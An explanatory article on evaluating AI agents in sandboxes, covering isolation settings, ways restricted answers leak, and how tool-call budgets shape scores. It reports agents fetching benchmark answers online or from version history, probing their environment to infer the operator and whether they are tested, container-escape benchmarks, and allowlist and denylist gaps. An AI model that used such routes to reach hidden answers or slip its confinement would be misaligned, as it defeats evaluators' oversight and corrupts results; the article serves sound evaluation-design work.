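# Running model-written code in sandboxes during AI evaluations: tool-call budgets, runtime logs and attempts to reach restricted data

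## What happens when a model runs code during an evaluation?

An agent evaluation is a test in which a language model works on a task over many steps and an evaluator scores the result. Many of these tests require running code, for example to repair a program, analyse a table of data or break into a practice server. A language model produces only text, so another program has to run the code it writes. Evaluators run that code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files, machines and networks. The score depends on the model's ability, what the code could reach from inside the sandbox and how many steps the evaluator allowed.

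### The parts of an evaluation

A scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and the loop that let a model act as well as answer. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which chooses an action, receives the result and continues. The evaluator's software, called the harness, starts the sandbox, passes the agent's requests into it and keeps the log. It then calls the grader, which scores the agent's submission. A grader may be a few lines of code that compare two numbers, a suite of software tests, another language model or a person.

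Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide an evaluation in much the same way, but the terms vary. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" for the scaffold, "evaluation harness" for the evaluator's software and "trial" for a single attempt. It also notes that the result of testing "an agent" reflects the model and the scaffold working together.

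### One run, from prompt to grade

Suppose an evaluator has two years of daily hire counts for each of the 40 stations in a city's bicycle-hire scheme. The evaluator withholds the last month (30 days, or 1,200 counts) and asks an agent to predict those counts from the other 23 months. A run is one attempt by one agent at this task, from the first prompt to the final submission.

The harness starts a fresh sandbox and copies the 23 months of data into it, along with an empty table for the predictions. Real sandboxes can run on modest hardware. In *CODA-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of data-heavy coding tasks, each sandbox has Python 3.11, the common data-analysis libraries, 4 GB of memory and two processor cores, and each task has a limit of 600 seconds. The agent there can read the data directories but not write to them, so it can't change the data to suit its answer.

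Next the harness sends the model the prompt and a list of tools. The model's reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, execute code, read a file or search. In this run, the call contains a command to print the first ten lines of the hire table. The call is only text, so nothing runs until the harness passes the command to the sandbox. The harness then adds the command's output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.

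The model can now see the column names, and its second tool call runs a script that counts the missing days. Its third runs a script to fit a forecasting model, but the script fails because it misspells a column name. The model receives the error message like any other output and corrects the spelling in its next call. Kirgis and colleagues describe loops that range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. The transcript is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results. The runtime log is the transcript plus any records of processes, files and network traffic that the evaluator makes during the run.

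In Inspect, the evaluation framework that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) open-sourced in May 2024, the standard agent keeps running until the model calls a special submit tool. Inspect doesn't end the run when the model stops calling tools because, according to AISI's *ReAct Agent*, models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it. When that happens, Inspect sends a stock message asking the model to carry on or to submit. A run can also end when it uses up its budget, a limit the evaluator sets on tool calls, messages, tokens, time or money. AISI's *Agent Basics* advises evaluators always to set a limit so that an agent stuck in a loop eventually stops.

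The bicycle agent saves its predictions and calls the submit tool. The harness hands the file to the grader, which holds the 1,200 true counts; no copy of them was ever in the sandbox. The grader then works out the mean absolute error, the average distance between each prediction p and the true count y:

MAE = (1/1,200) × Σ |pᵢ − yᵢ|

If the result is below 10 hires a day, the run passes.

Published benchmarks follow this pattern with variations. *MLE-bench* (2024), which uses machine-learning competitions from the Kaggle website, requires a single data file per competition. The agent may check that the file is valid as often as it likes, but the checker gives no score, so the agent cannot use it to tune its answers. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) grades software projects in a fresh container without anything the agent installed by hand, so a project that worked only because of such an installation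 will fail. These graders check the state at the end of the run rather than the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports a successful booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Why the model stays outside the sandbox

In the run above, the model's code executed in the sandbox while the model itself ran elsewhere, usually on its provider's servers. Inspect works this way. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that the main evaluation process handles the tool call, and only the work the tool requests, such as a shell command, runs in the sandbox. The sandbox then returns the output and reports whether the command succeeded.

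AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a post from August 2025, gives security as one reason to keep the harness outside the sandbox. Inspect sends commands in from outside, so whatever happens inside begins with a command that Inspect issued. Evaluators can also switch to a stronger sandbox without rebuilding the agent. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* adds that the harness needs credentials, billing details and audit logs of the model's behaviour, and that the separation keeps these away from model-written code. OpenAI accepts running both on one machine as a convenience for prototypes.

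The sandbox boundary is imperfect in both directions. AISI was already considering whether an agent might attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox, through the material that passes back out. Blocking the sandbox's network access also doesn't stop a custom tool in the evaluation process from using the internet, or a web search that the model's provider runs on its own servers. METR's *Isolation Levels*, a guide to an evaluation platform that also calls the model from outside the sandboxes, tells evaluators to treat enabling a provider's tools as granting network access.

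Claude Code and Codex CLI are complete command-line programs with their own scaffolds, and evaluators often want to test them as they are. AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes how Inspect runs such a program inside the sandbox, which puts the scaffold there too instead of outside as usual. A small relay in the sandbox passes the program's model requests to Inspect, which calls the model from outside. The bridge disables the provider's web search unless the evaluator allows it, because that search would bypass the sandbox's network rules.

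### Two reasons for confinement

An agent's score should come from doing the task. If the bicycle agent found the missing month's counts on the city's open-data website, it could get a perfect result, and the evaluator would learn nothing about its forecasting. Those counts are restricted data, meaning data the agent is not meant to reach in the evaluation, such as answers, hidden test data, later versions of a codebase or outside systems. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which web-browsing agents navigated to the benchmark's own dataset online and coding agents read later versions of a codebase from its version history. They also cite capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the agent has to find a secret string, where agents found the string in online blogs.

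The other reason for confinement is to keep code under test from affecting people or systems outside the test. A badly written loop in the bicycle task could send the city's website thousands of requests a minute, and an agent with a security task could attack the wrong address. In its 2025 post, AISI said that accidental damage to infrastructure was the primary concern at the time, but that it was increasingly running evaluations that test whether an agent can escape.

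A measure that serves one of these purposes may not serve the other. Cutting off network access protects the city's website, but it doesn't stop the model from finding answers left in a folder on the same machine. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes a setup with the opposite gap. Its agents start in a workspace without the grader's code, the simulator or earlier results, but their commands run on a shared host. The paper therefore calls the setup "task-level content isolation" rather than a security sandbox.

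### What total isolation costs

The simplest policy is to refuse all outbound access, meaning any connection from the sandbox to an outside system. Some evaluations can work without it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) disables the network for its data-analysis agents and fixes the versions of their analysis libraries in advance.

It works less well when nobody can predict what the agent will need. *BixBench3* (2026) sets computational-biology tasks on the scale of a research study and tells agents to install packages and download standard reference data: "Lean toward fetching what you need rather than guessing." An agent without the right library may fail a task it understands, and the grader will record the same failure as for an agent that didn't understand the task. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks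 and adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%.

Evaluators who need some outside access usually write an allowlist, which names the destinations a sandbox may contact and blocks all others. METR's sandboxes, for example, start with no internet access, and an evaluator can then allow the Python package index by name. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), on training coding agents, observes that the same network that lets an agent install packages also offers the published fix for the bug it is supposed to repair. An allowlist reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a package is a bundle of files chosen by someone else and can contain data.

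### One download, three histories

At its thirty-first tool call in the bicycle run, the agent tries to install a package called cyclecounts, also invented. One of the package's functions repairs gaps in hire records, which the agent has been struggling with. Another downloads the city's published counts for any month, including the one the evaluator withheld. The agent's full message before the call is "I'll use a library that supports this format." The run ends with an error of 9.6 hires a day and passes.

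Three different runs could have produced the error of 9.6. Perhaps the sandbox refused the connection, and the agent wrote its own repair routine and reached 9.6 unaided. Perhaps the installation succeeded and the agent used only the repair function. Or perhaps its forecasts were actually off by 12.8 at every station, and it downloaded the true counts for 10 of the 40 stations and copied them in. That would reduce the error at those 10 stations to zero and the average over all 40 to 0.75 × 12.8 = 9.6.

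In all three cases the installation command is an attempted access, meaning an action aimed at the network or at restricted data, whether or not it succeeded. A flagged run is one that a rule, a person or a reviewer model (a language model that reads transcripts and labels behaviour in them) has marked as suspect. Whether an installation command gets a run flagged depends heavily on who is running the test. In BixBench3, the agent was following its instructions. *Scientific Agents* (2026) reports successful package installations in 90 runs as ordinary work, though it gave a score of zero to any run flagged for looking up a dataset. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* checks every transcript for network use, including package installation. *Agentic Distributional Regression* (2026) has the strictest rule, counting any network access, and even a command that lists the packages already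 installed, as a breach of integrity.

Refusing a connection protects the score but doesn't show what the model intended. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), the sandbox refused all 425 requests to public code-hosting sites, which were spread over 26 of 86 audited tasks. The benchmark's own repositories are public, so some of those requests might have returned reference solutions if allowed, but according to the paper this is not established. Where connections do succeed, attempts can still outnumber confirmed downloads. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports 455 commands directed at the original code's source and 21 confirmed downloads, 13 of them in runs that the grader had scored as solved.

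For the bicycle run, an evaluator would have to check whether the connection succeeded, which of the package's functions the agent then called, and whether the predictions for ten stations match the true counts exactly, because the 9.6 is consistent with any answer to these questions.

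## How is the code confined, and what can it still reach?

In the bicycle example, the evaluator chose the sandbox's settings before the run began, and those settings determined whether the cyclecounts download could succeed. They cover which tools the agent has, how firmly the sandbox separates the agent's code from the machine it runs on, and which outside systems the code can contact. AISI calls these tooling isolation, host isolation and network isolation in the sandboxing protocol for its Inspect toolkit.

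### Tooling, host and network

Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code at all. If the bicycle agent's only tool displayed rows of a table, the agent could study the hire counts but couldn't install anything, regardless of the network settings. It also couldn't fit a forecasting model, so the evaluator has to give it a way to run code. Doing so removes most of the control that tooling isolation provides, because an agent that can run shell commands can do whatever the installed software can do.

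Host isolation is meant to stop the agent's code from escaping the sandbox or compromising the host, the machine the sandbox runs on. Network isolation controls the code's contact with external systems, including the internet. A sandbox can be strict about one type of isolation and loose about another, and some restrictions can make the task impossible. AISI built its own toolkit partly because some existing products ran Python code securely but gave the agent no access to the internet or to a file system.

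The protocol is a guide to choosing how much isolation an evaluation needs. AISI's general rule is that a more capable model or a higher-stakes evaluation needs a more secure sandbox. AISI leaves the decision to each evaluation's senior owner and technical lead, who consider its particular risks. In the bicycle forecast, little could go wrong beyond a runaway script, so a container with no network access would probably be enough. A test of whether an agent can break out of its sandbox needs much stronger isolation, because an agent that succeeds will be outside the first barrier.

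The toolkit has three plugins for these needs. The Docker Compose plugin runs one or more containers and is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plugin handles more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The Proxmox plugin provides virtual machines, which AISI recommends for high-risk evaluations.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container is a group of ordinary processes that can see only a restricted set of files, users and network connections. All the containers on a machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices, so a serious flaw in the kernel can expose the host directly. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on virtual hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. If an agent's code takes control of the virtual machine's kernel, it must still get past the hypervisor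 to reach the host. But containers start faster and use less memory, which matters to an evaluator with thousands of runs to complete.

For added protection, evaluators sometimes give the agent a user account with few rights inside the container. AISI's Inspect documentation warns against relying on this with an adversarial model, because a capable one may obtain administrator rights in the container. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. Evaluators also have to keep the container software and the host up to date, since Inspect checks only that Docker has the features it needs.

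An evaluator can accidentally undo the sandbox's isolation from the host. Sharing a host folder with the sandbox is a quick way to supply data, but an agent that can write to the folder can change files outside the sandbox, possibly including the settings for later runs. Inspect therefore blocks writable shared folders unless the evaluator explicitly allows them. Evaluators can instead share the folder as read-only or copy the data into the sandbox. These checks apply only to shared folders, so other privileges that an evaluator grants to a container may still expose the host.

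### Four network settings

With no network, code in the sandbox can use only what the evaluator put there. This suits tasks whose materials the evaluator can list in advance, including the bicycle forecast if the sandbox already contains the forecasting libraries. The agent can still read every file its account can access, and tools that run outside the sandbox keep their own network connections. Because there is no outbound traffic to inspect, the evidence of an attempted download is the command and any error message it produced.

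Inspect turns the network off when it writes the container's configuration itself. A custom configuration replaces Inspect's version entirely, so if the evaluator leaves out the line that turns the network off, Docker Compose gives the container outbound internet access by default.

An internal network lets the containers in a sandbox contact one another but nothing outside. This allows tasks that need a database, a practice website or a server to attack. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent might work in one container while the practice server runs in another. The agent can reach whatever the server makes available, and the answer string must be somewhere in that environment for the task to be solvable. The evaluator runs both ends of every connection, so they can log the requests the server receives and compare them with the agent's commands.

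The next setting is an allowlist, often enforced by a proxy. Outbound requests must pass through this server, which can forward the permitted ones and refuse the rest. An agent can then install packages or call a language model without having access to the whole internet. The proxy can also record the time, destination and size of each request, including the refused ones, although encryption usually hides the contents.

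Suppose the bicycle agent's allowlist contains only the Python package index. The proxy would record the download of cyclecounts. If the agent then called the function that fetches hire counts, the package would try to contact the city's website, and the proxy would block and record the request. But if the package itself included the past counts, the agent could read the missing month from its own disk, and the proxy's record would look the same as for an agent that used only the repair function.

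This is a general problem with allowlists, because the agent can reach anything the permitted services hold or will fetch from elsewhere. If service A retrieves material from site B on request, allowing A gives the agent access to that material even though B isn't on the list. A service that accepts uploads can also carry data out. An evaluator therefore has to find out what each service does before allowing it. They can restrict access further, for example by running a private copy of the package index that contains only packages they have examined.

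An agent with very limited network access can still learn a lot about its environment. AISI asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to find out what it could about how and why it had been deployed. At first, the setup blocked all external network access except through internal proxies to language models. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name, worked out part of AISI's cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of its research. Some of the clues were domain names in the network configuration and in the certificates used for secure connections. Such information could help an agent work out whether it was in a test.

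Open internet access permits the widest range of work, including research on the live web and tasks like those in BixBench3. It also lets the agent reach published answers and other people's systems. Evaluators can still log connections and set alerts on them. In one of the 2026 incidents, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system, but only after the agent had acted on a real software project. Open access also makes scores harder to compare over time, because web pages may change or disappear between runs.

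### Keeping the answers out of the sandbox

Evaluators can do without outside access if they can anticipate what the agent needs. In *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems*, Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026) disabled the network for STEMBench, a set of twelve research problems in high-energy physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. They did so because internet access "would turn problems with published solutions into retrieval exercises." The harness instead places between 0.1 and 12 GB of data in the sandbox for the agent to work on.

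A configuration file for each task lists the data files and labels each one as training data, test input, auxiliary material or ground truth. The harness makes only the public files available, which the agent can read but not change. The agent writes its work to a separate solution folder. The ground truth stays on the host, along with two reference solutions, one a simple baseline and the other a reproduction of a published method.

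In one task, the agent estimates eleven physical quantities, such as magnetic field strength, from each simulated spectrum of light from the Sun's surface. It receives 100,000 training spectra with their correct values, 10,000 test spectra without them, the wavelengths and a list of the files. The correct values for the test spectra, 110,000 numbers in all, never enter the sandbox, so the agent can't find them by searching the files there.

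The harness includes only files with a public role, so a mistake in the list is more likely to leave out a useful file than to expose an answer. Someone could still expose an answer by mistakenly giving its file a public role.

Each scientific field has its own container image, a ready-made copy of the software environment with every permitted package installed. For the solar task, the packages include standard libraries for statistics, machine learning and fast numerical code. If a library isn't in the image, the agent has to work without it or write the missing functions itself.

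The environment can also affect the score. An early pilot of STEMBench ran before its developers fixed a problem with the containers' access to graphics processors. Avanesyan and colleagues say the missing acceleration may have cut some runs short. A low pilot score could therefore have reflected a slow sandbox as well as a weak solution, and they don't compare the pilot's scores with the main results.

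STEMBench also limits the tools around the shell. Its format checker reports missing files and errors but never a score, and its data viewer won't open some file types that can run code when opened. Eight tasks come with a local collection of papers and notes, so an evaluator can test literature search without opening the network, though the published results are for agents without those search tools. The prompt also tells agents not to look outside the workspace for existing solutions, hidden answers or grader code. This instruction doesn't block access, but an agent that looks anyway is violating an explicit rule.

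Grading takes place after the run ends, on the host that holds the answers, so any code in a submission has to stay confined during grading too. In the solar task, the agent has to submit a program that calculates a spectrum from its estimated quantities. The grader runs this program in a separate container with a read-only file system, no network, no administrator rights and no access to the answers. The program returns its spectra, and the grader does the comparison outside the container. In one of the physics tasks, the grader trains a submitted model and then applies it to hidden files, so the agent's code has to handle withheld data before it can receive a score.

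Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) faced a similar risk in *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?*, but they confined each command separately. Their benchmark, MolDraft, gives an agent a drawing of a molecule and asks for the three-dimensional position of every atom. The 300 reference structures come from public databases and published papers, so an agent with internet access might look up the coordinates instead of working them out. The harness supplies the drawing as an anonymised image, with no chemical formula.

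Every shell command in MolDraft runs in its own user, mount and network namespaces. A namespace is a Linux kernel feature that gives a process a separate view of part of the system, here the user accounts, the file system and the network. Containers also use namespaces, but STEMBench keeps one container for the whole run. In MolDraft, each new command can see the drawing, the working directory and the installed software, but it cannot reach the internet, the reference structures or the answer key.

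Files in the working directory carry over from one command to the next, so the agent can build a molecule gradually. Network connections should not carry over. If one command started a local server, the next would have a different network view and shouldn't be able to contact it. This matters little for building a molecule, but for a task that involves testing a web application, a container that lasts for the whole run would be more convenient.

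Both designs protect well against an agent that searches for the answers, because the answers aren't anywhere its code can read. They protect less well against an attack on the host, because containers and namespaces both depend on the shared kernel. This seems a reasonable compromise for scientific tasks with no hazardous content.

Neither design affects what the model learned in training. A model may reproduce a published molecule or a standard solution from memory without opening a file or making a connection that could be recorded. Xu and colleagues suggest adding structures from recent publications to reduce overlap with training data.

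### Restricted data already inside

Disabling the network doesn't stop an agent from finding an answer that is already in the sandbox. Coding benchmarks often take a real bug and ask the agent to repair the code from before the fix. The project's folder usually contains its version history, and setting the visible files back to an earlier date doesn't delete the later versions, so the agent may be able to read the official fix there. Some of the coding agents in the cases collected by Kirgis and colleagues saw later code this way. The evaluator can remove everything after the starting point. Removing the earlier history as well would be simpler, but a programmer might legitimately use it to learn why the code was written in a certain way.

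The code may also be able to reach results from previous runs. Inspect gives each run its own sandbox, but a shared folder or reused working directory can give a new run access to old predictions, transcripts or downloaded packages. The sandbox may also contain answer files because someone copied in a whole benchmark folder when the agent needed only part of it.

Evaluators sometimes leave such a file in place and restrict who can read it. This is less secure than leaving the file out, because the agent may obtain administrator rights or a tool may read the file on its behalf. According to AISI's documentation, a file-reading tool in Inspect uses the sandbox's default account unless its developer specifies another, and if that account is the administrator's, the tool can normally open files that the agent's own account can't.

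Restricted data can appear in a project's tests or, by coincidence, elsewhere in the project. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a coding agent lacks a fact it needs, so they had to be sure the fact was missing. In one experiment they removed certain values from a project and counted how many tests the agent's code then failed. The tests stated the expected values, so the researchers had to withhold the tests as well. They also had to check the random numbers used to generate each project, because a hidden value might appear somewhere else or match an ordinary index number. Two of the eight numbers failed that check.

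In another part of the study, the test names revealed rules the model was not supposed to have, so the researchers replaced them with a count of tests per file. Searching only for files called "answers" would not have found either problem.

### What a denylist leaves readable

Mohammadi and colleagues also show how hard it is to block access to restricted data on the same machine the models use. In some of their trials, models had to update code for four invented software libraries without seeing the code or the rules for the change. The models ran through command-line programs on a machine that also held the answers. Under four early versions of the sandbox policy, models could read answer keys, other tasks, files from other trials or the scripts that generated the tasks, so the researchers excluded all runs made under those policies.

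The researchers' final policy is a denylist, which blocks named locations and permits the rest. It blocks the entire project folder, including the reference answers and all earlier transcripts, then reopens the trial's own empty folder and the settings that the command-line program needs. They chose a denylist because the program has to load its own files, its libraries and an interpreter before it can start, and a policy that blocked the whole machine would have to reopen all of these.

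Even this policy was too strict for one program, OpenAI's Codex CLI, which tried to read a blocked file as it started and failed before it had contacted the model. A score of zero under this policy would have reflected only this start-up failure. With a looser sandbox, and with the rules and code supplied in the prompt, Codex CLI met every requirement in 12 of 24 trials. The researchers left those trials out of their main results because the conditions were different.

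Other locations on the machine stayed readable under the final policy, and the paper says, "we do not claim total isolation." It claims only that the answers existed nowhere outside the blocked folder. This is believable because the researchers had invented the libraries and written the rules by hand. The results are also consistent with the claim. In all 154 trials without the rules, the models met none of the 12 requirements, and a leaked answer key would probably have produced at least a few successes.

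In a separate experiment in the same paper, Mohammadi and colleagues gave a coding program called opencode an isolated copy of a project to work in. The program looks for the top of a project by moving up through the surrounding folders, so it left the copy and searched the larger repository for its task file. The researchers treated this as a fault in their setup and excluded the configuration. Nothing suggests that the search was an attempt to find the answers, but the program might have found them if they had been in the surrounding folders.

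A denylist is safe only if the evaluator knows every place where the answer might be. That was feasible for four invented libraries. A copy of a public codebase might be in a package cache, an old download or another user's folder, so the evaluator would have to search the rest of the machine before relying on a denylist.

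## How does a limit on tool calls change the score?

A limit on tool calls ends stuck runs, but it also stops some agents before they finish, and a pass-or-fail grader treats an unfinished task as a failed one. The bicycle agent tried to install cyclecounts on its thirty-first tool call. A limit of 30 calls would have prevented that attempt, but it might also have left the agent with no forecast to submit.

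### What the limits count

A limit on tool calls restricts how often an agent can act, which favours agents that do a lot in each call. One shell call, for example, can run a script containing fifty commands. The evaluator also has to define what counts as a call. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave search agents a tool that accepts several queries at once, and counted each query, rather than each use of the tool, towards the budget.

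A limit on messages counts the prompts, the model's replies and the tool results together. In STEMBench, Avanesyan and colleagues allow 200 messages per run and declare a budget of 200 tool calls, but the tool-call budget never stops a run. A call and its result normally take two messages, so an agent that makes one call per reply runs out of messages after about 100 calls. An agent that puts several calls into one reply can make more calls before it reaches the limit.

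A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A limit on total tokens usually covers everything the model reads and writes during the run. Most harnesses send the whole conversation back to the model at each step, so each step uses more tokens than the last. Suppose each call adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 3,000 at the third, for a total of 500 × n × (n + 1) after n steps. STEMBench's limit of one million tokens would then allow 44 steps. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per call because it prints whole files would get 31. Liu and colleagues avoid much of this growth by discarding all but the latest tool output.

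A limit on tokens per reply differs in that it cuts off one reply without ending the run. A model that reasons at length before acting may reach the limit before writing its tool call, so the action never happens.

Evaluators can also limit how much text the model receives at each step. *BudgetBench* (Rao and Jaggi, 2026) distinguishes this limit from the context window, which is the most text a model can accept at once, and from the total used over the task. A model that could accept 32,000 tokens might receive only 4,000 at each step and still use a million over the whole run. Once the conversation outgrows the limit, the scaffold has to drop the older parts, summarise them or search them for relevant passages. This mainly hurts agents that need a detail from early in the run.

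Time limits cut off agents whose model is slow, whose code takes a long time to run, or whose model provider is slow to respond. STEMBench allows one hour per run, and a single piece of code may use at most 40 minutes of it.

A spending limit combines several of these quantities. Liu and colleagues calculate the cost of a run as the price of its tokens plus a fixed tenth of a cent for each tool call. A spending limit stops agents with expensive models first. Prices also change, so ten dollars may buy a different amount of work next year.

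### The score at a budget

The score at budget B is the share of tasks that an agent solves within B calls. If there are N tasks and the agent needs cᵢ calls to solve task i, then

S(B) = (1/N) × (number of tasks with cᵢ ≤ B)

A task that the agent never solves has an infinite cᵢ and doesn't count at any budget.

Changing the limit on tool calls can by itself reverse the ranking of two models. In an invented example with a benchmark of 100 tasks, model A can solve 30 tasks within 20 calls and another 30 with between 21 and 100 calls. Model B can solve 50, all within 20 calls. With a budget of 20 calls, B leads by 50 to 30, but with a budget of 100, A leads by 60 to 50. If A's slower solutions are spread evenly between 21 and 100 calls, A matches B's score at about 73 calls. With a budget of 50, an evaluator would report about 41 for A and 50 for B, and readers couldn't tell that A would solve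 more tasks with a larger budget.

Which of these results is right depends on the claim being made, as Kirgis and colleagues argue about token limits in tests of hacking ability. If a benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general ability to carry out attacks, a limit that stops the agent early makes the score a poor measure. If it is meant to measure one combination of model, scaffold and budget, the score is accurate but may not apply to someone with a larger budget. A's score of 30 is therefore a sound measure only of what A can do in 20 calls.

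The formula also assumes that the limit stops a run without otherwise changing it. In that case, the evaluator can run the agent once with a budget of 100 calls, record how many calls it used to solve each task, and work out the score at every smaller budget. This doesn't work if the agent knows its budget. An agent with 20 calls may skip exploration it would do with 100, so the evaluator needs separate runs at each budget.

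### Experiments that vary the number of calls

Liu and colleagues tested this on coding by running Gemini 3 Flash Preview on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The model ran in a simple scaffold with a shell as its tool. Some runs only limited the agent's budget. In others, the scaffold also showed the agent how much it had used.

| Call budget | Agent sees its budget | Tasks solved | Mean calls used | Mean cost per task |
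|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 36.8% | 46.0 | 18.50¢ |
| 60 | No | 53.2% | 50.7 | 20.40¢ |
| 70 | No | 63.0% | 53.6 | 21.59¢ |
| 50 | Yes | 55.4% | 45.7 | 18.88¢ |
| 70 | Yes | 70.0% | 55.1 | 23.31¢ |

Without the display, raising the budget from 50 to 70 calls increased the number of solved tasks from 184 to 315, although the agent used only 7.6 more calls per task on average. Many runs must have been close to finishing when the lower limit stopped them. The score still rose by almost ten points between 60 and 70 calls.

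When so many runs finish near the limit, small differences in efficiency have large effects on the score. Suppose another agent did the same work in one sixth fewer calls. With a budget of 50 calls, it would finish everything the original finishes with 60, so it would score 53.2% instead of 36.8%. A reader who saw only the scores would probably conclude that the second agent was much better at fixing bugs. Kirgis and colleagues list the same problem with timeouts, where slight gains in efficiency can produce large differences in accuracy.

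Web search gave a very different result. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching to answer, Liu and colleagues gave a standard agent separate budgets for searches and page visits. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent's accuracy was 10.3% when allowed 10 searches and 10 page visits, 10.5% at 30 of each, 12.4% at 50 and 12.6% at 100. The agent made only about 14 searches per question even when it could make 100. According to Liu and colleagues, it stopped because it had found an answer that seemed good enough or because it was stuck.

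The share of runs that reach a limit is a poor guide to how much the limit lowers the score, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show. With a budget of 30 searches, the agent used all 30 on 42.8% of the questions. With a budget of 100, it used all 100 on only 2.6%, but accuracy rose by just one point, from 9.0% to 10.0%. The agent apparently couldn't answer most of the questions it was still working on after 30 searches, even when it was allowed 100.

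*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (Dragic, Rio and Ifrah, 2026) varied the budget from 10 to 50 tool calls for an agent that answers questions about an invented bicycle factory. The agent, which used DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to find the relevant rules and tables before it could calculate an answer. On the larger of two question sets (258 questions), it scored 63.6% with a budget of 10 calls. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 30 calls and then levelled off. The number of questions on which the agent ran out of calls fell from 118 to 11 over the same range.

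With enough budget, this agent took about 13 turns per question on average, but budgets below 20 calls frequently cut the search short. The budget has to be large enough for the long runs, and the average is a poor guide to their length.

Dragic and colleagues also made the agent answer when its calls ran out. With a budget of 10 calls, it finished voluntarily on 140 questions but scored the equivalent of about 164 correct answers, so the forced answers must have earned at least 24 of those. A harness that stopped the agent and recorded a failure instead would have produced a lower score from the same searches.

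Some tasks need far fewer calls. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether agents can work out what someone in a conversation is referring to. Gemini 3 Flash answered 23.2% of 280 examples correctly with one call, 63.9% with six and 73.9% with sixteen. The first five additional calls added about eight points each, and the next ten added about one point each. These figures are for one model, and the benchmark's other agents explored less.

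Scores on customer service tasks also levelled off early. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses the shop's tools. The average success rate rose from 47.8% with a limit of 10 calls to 59.0% with a limit of 30, and didn't change at 50. The average number of calls was the same at 30 and 50, which suggests that no run needed more than 30.

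A budget of 30 calls is ample for the factory questions and the retail tasks, but the coding agent could still benefit from more calls at 70. Evaluators cannot safely carry a budget over from one benchmark to another. Even within one benchmark, testing a range of budgets with one model may be a poor guide for a model that takes smaller steps.

### Telling the agent how much is left

In the coding experiment, showing the agent its budget raised the share of solved tasks from 36.8% to 55.4% with a limit of 50 calls, and from 63.0% to 70.0% with a limit of 70. An agent that could see its budget of 50 calls did slightly better, at a lower cost, than one that couldn't see its budget of 60.

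After each tool result, Liu and colleagues' Budget Tracker lists the calls used and the calls remaining, and the prompt explains how to behave at each stage. In the version for web search, the agent should try three to five varied queries at a time while at least 70% of the budget remains, then narrow its search, and use its last calls to check a single fact or finish the answer. The coding version adapts the wording to shell commands. Some of the improvement may come from this advice, and an agent with the advice but no counter might do nearly as well. An evaluator would need to test each alone to separate their effects.

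The tracker made much less difference in web search. With a budget of 100 searches and 100 page visits, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three sets of questions. These agents seldom came near their limits, so a small gain is to be expected if the tracker mainly helps an agent finish before a limit. On the retail tasks, it added 7.7 points with a limit of 10 calls and 4.2 points with a limit of 50. The gain at 50 is harder to explain by better timing, because the agent used fewer than seven calls on average.

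Agents also differ in how well they use a large budget. Liu and colleagues built a scaffold called BATS, which plans its searches, checks each proposed answer and starts another attempt if calls remain. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and the same tool-call limits of 100, it scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, against 12.6% for the standard agent. It also made about 87 searches per question instead of 14 and cost about $1.10 instead of 10 cents. A fair comparison therefore has to report actual use as well as the limit.

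Evaluations differ in whether they tell the model its budget. Dragic and colleagues told their agent its budget at the start and warned it when it had used about 80%. They had no comparison group without this information, so their curve applies only to agents that know their budget. STEMBench states its time, token and message limits in the instructions. Disclosing or withholding the budget can be fair if every model receives the same information, but scores from informed and uninformed agents don't belong in the same ranking. The coding results suggest that the gap between informed and uninformed scores can be larger than the gap between two models.

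### Time and tokens

A time limit can make a slower model look less capable. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve configurations of the Qwen models on ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark in which the agent reads a program's code and a description of a bug, then must write an input that makes the program crash. Each configuration attempted each task three times, and every model ran on the same type of graphics card.

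CyberGym's harness stops a run after 3,600 seconds. The researchers doubled the limit to 7,200 seconds because the shorter one had cut off the slowest models more often than the others, which would have biased their comparison of model sizes. They set no limit on steps or on the number of inputs an agent could submit.

The slowest models were dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, and the one in this study used 3 billion out of 35 billion. In the Qwen3.6 generation, the dense model with 27 billion parameters and the mixture-of-experts model each succeeded in 21 of 30 runs, but the mixture-of-experts model took less time. A tight enough time limit would have made the dense model look worse at finding crashes when it was only slower. Such a limit would also distort comparisons with models stored at lower numerical precision,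 because the lower precision changed how fast they solved tasks but not which tasks they solved.

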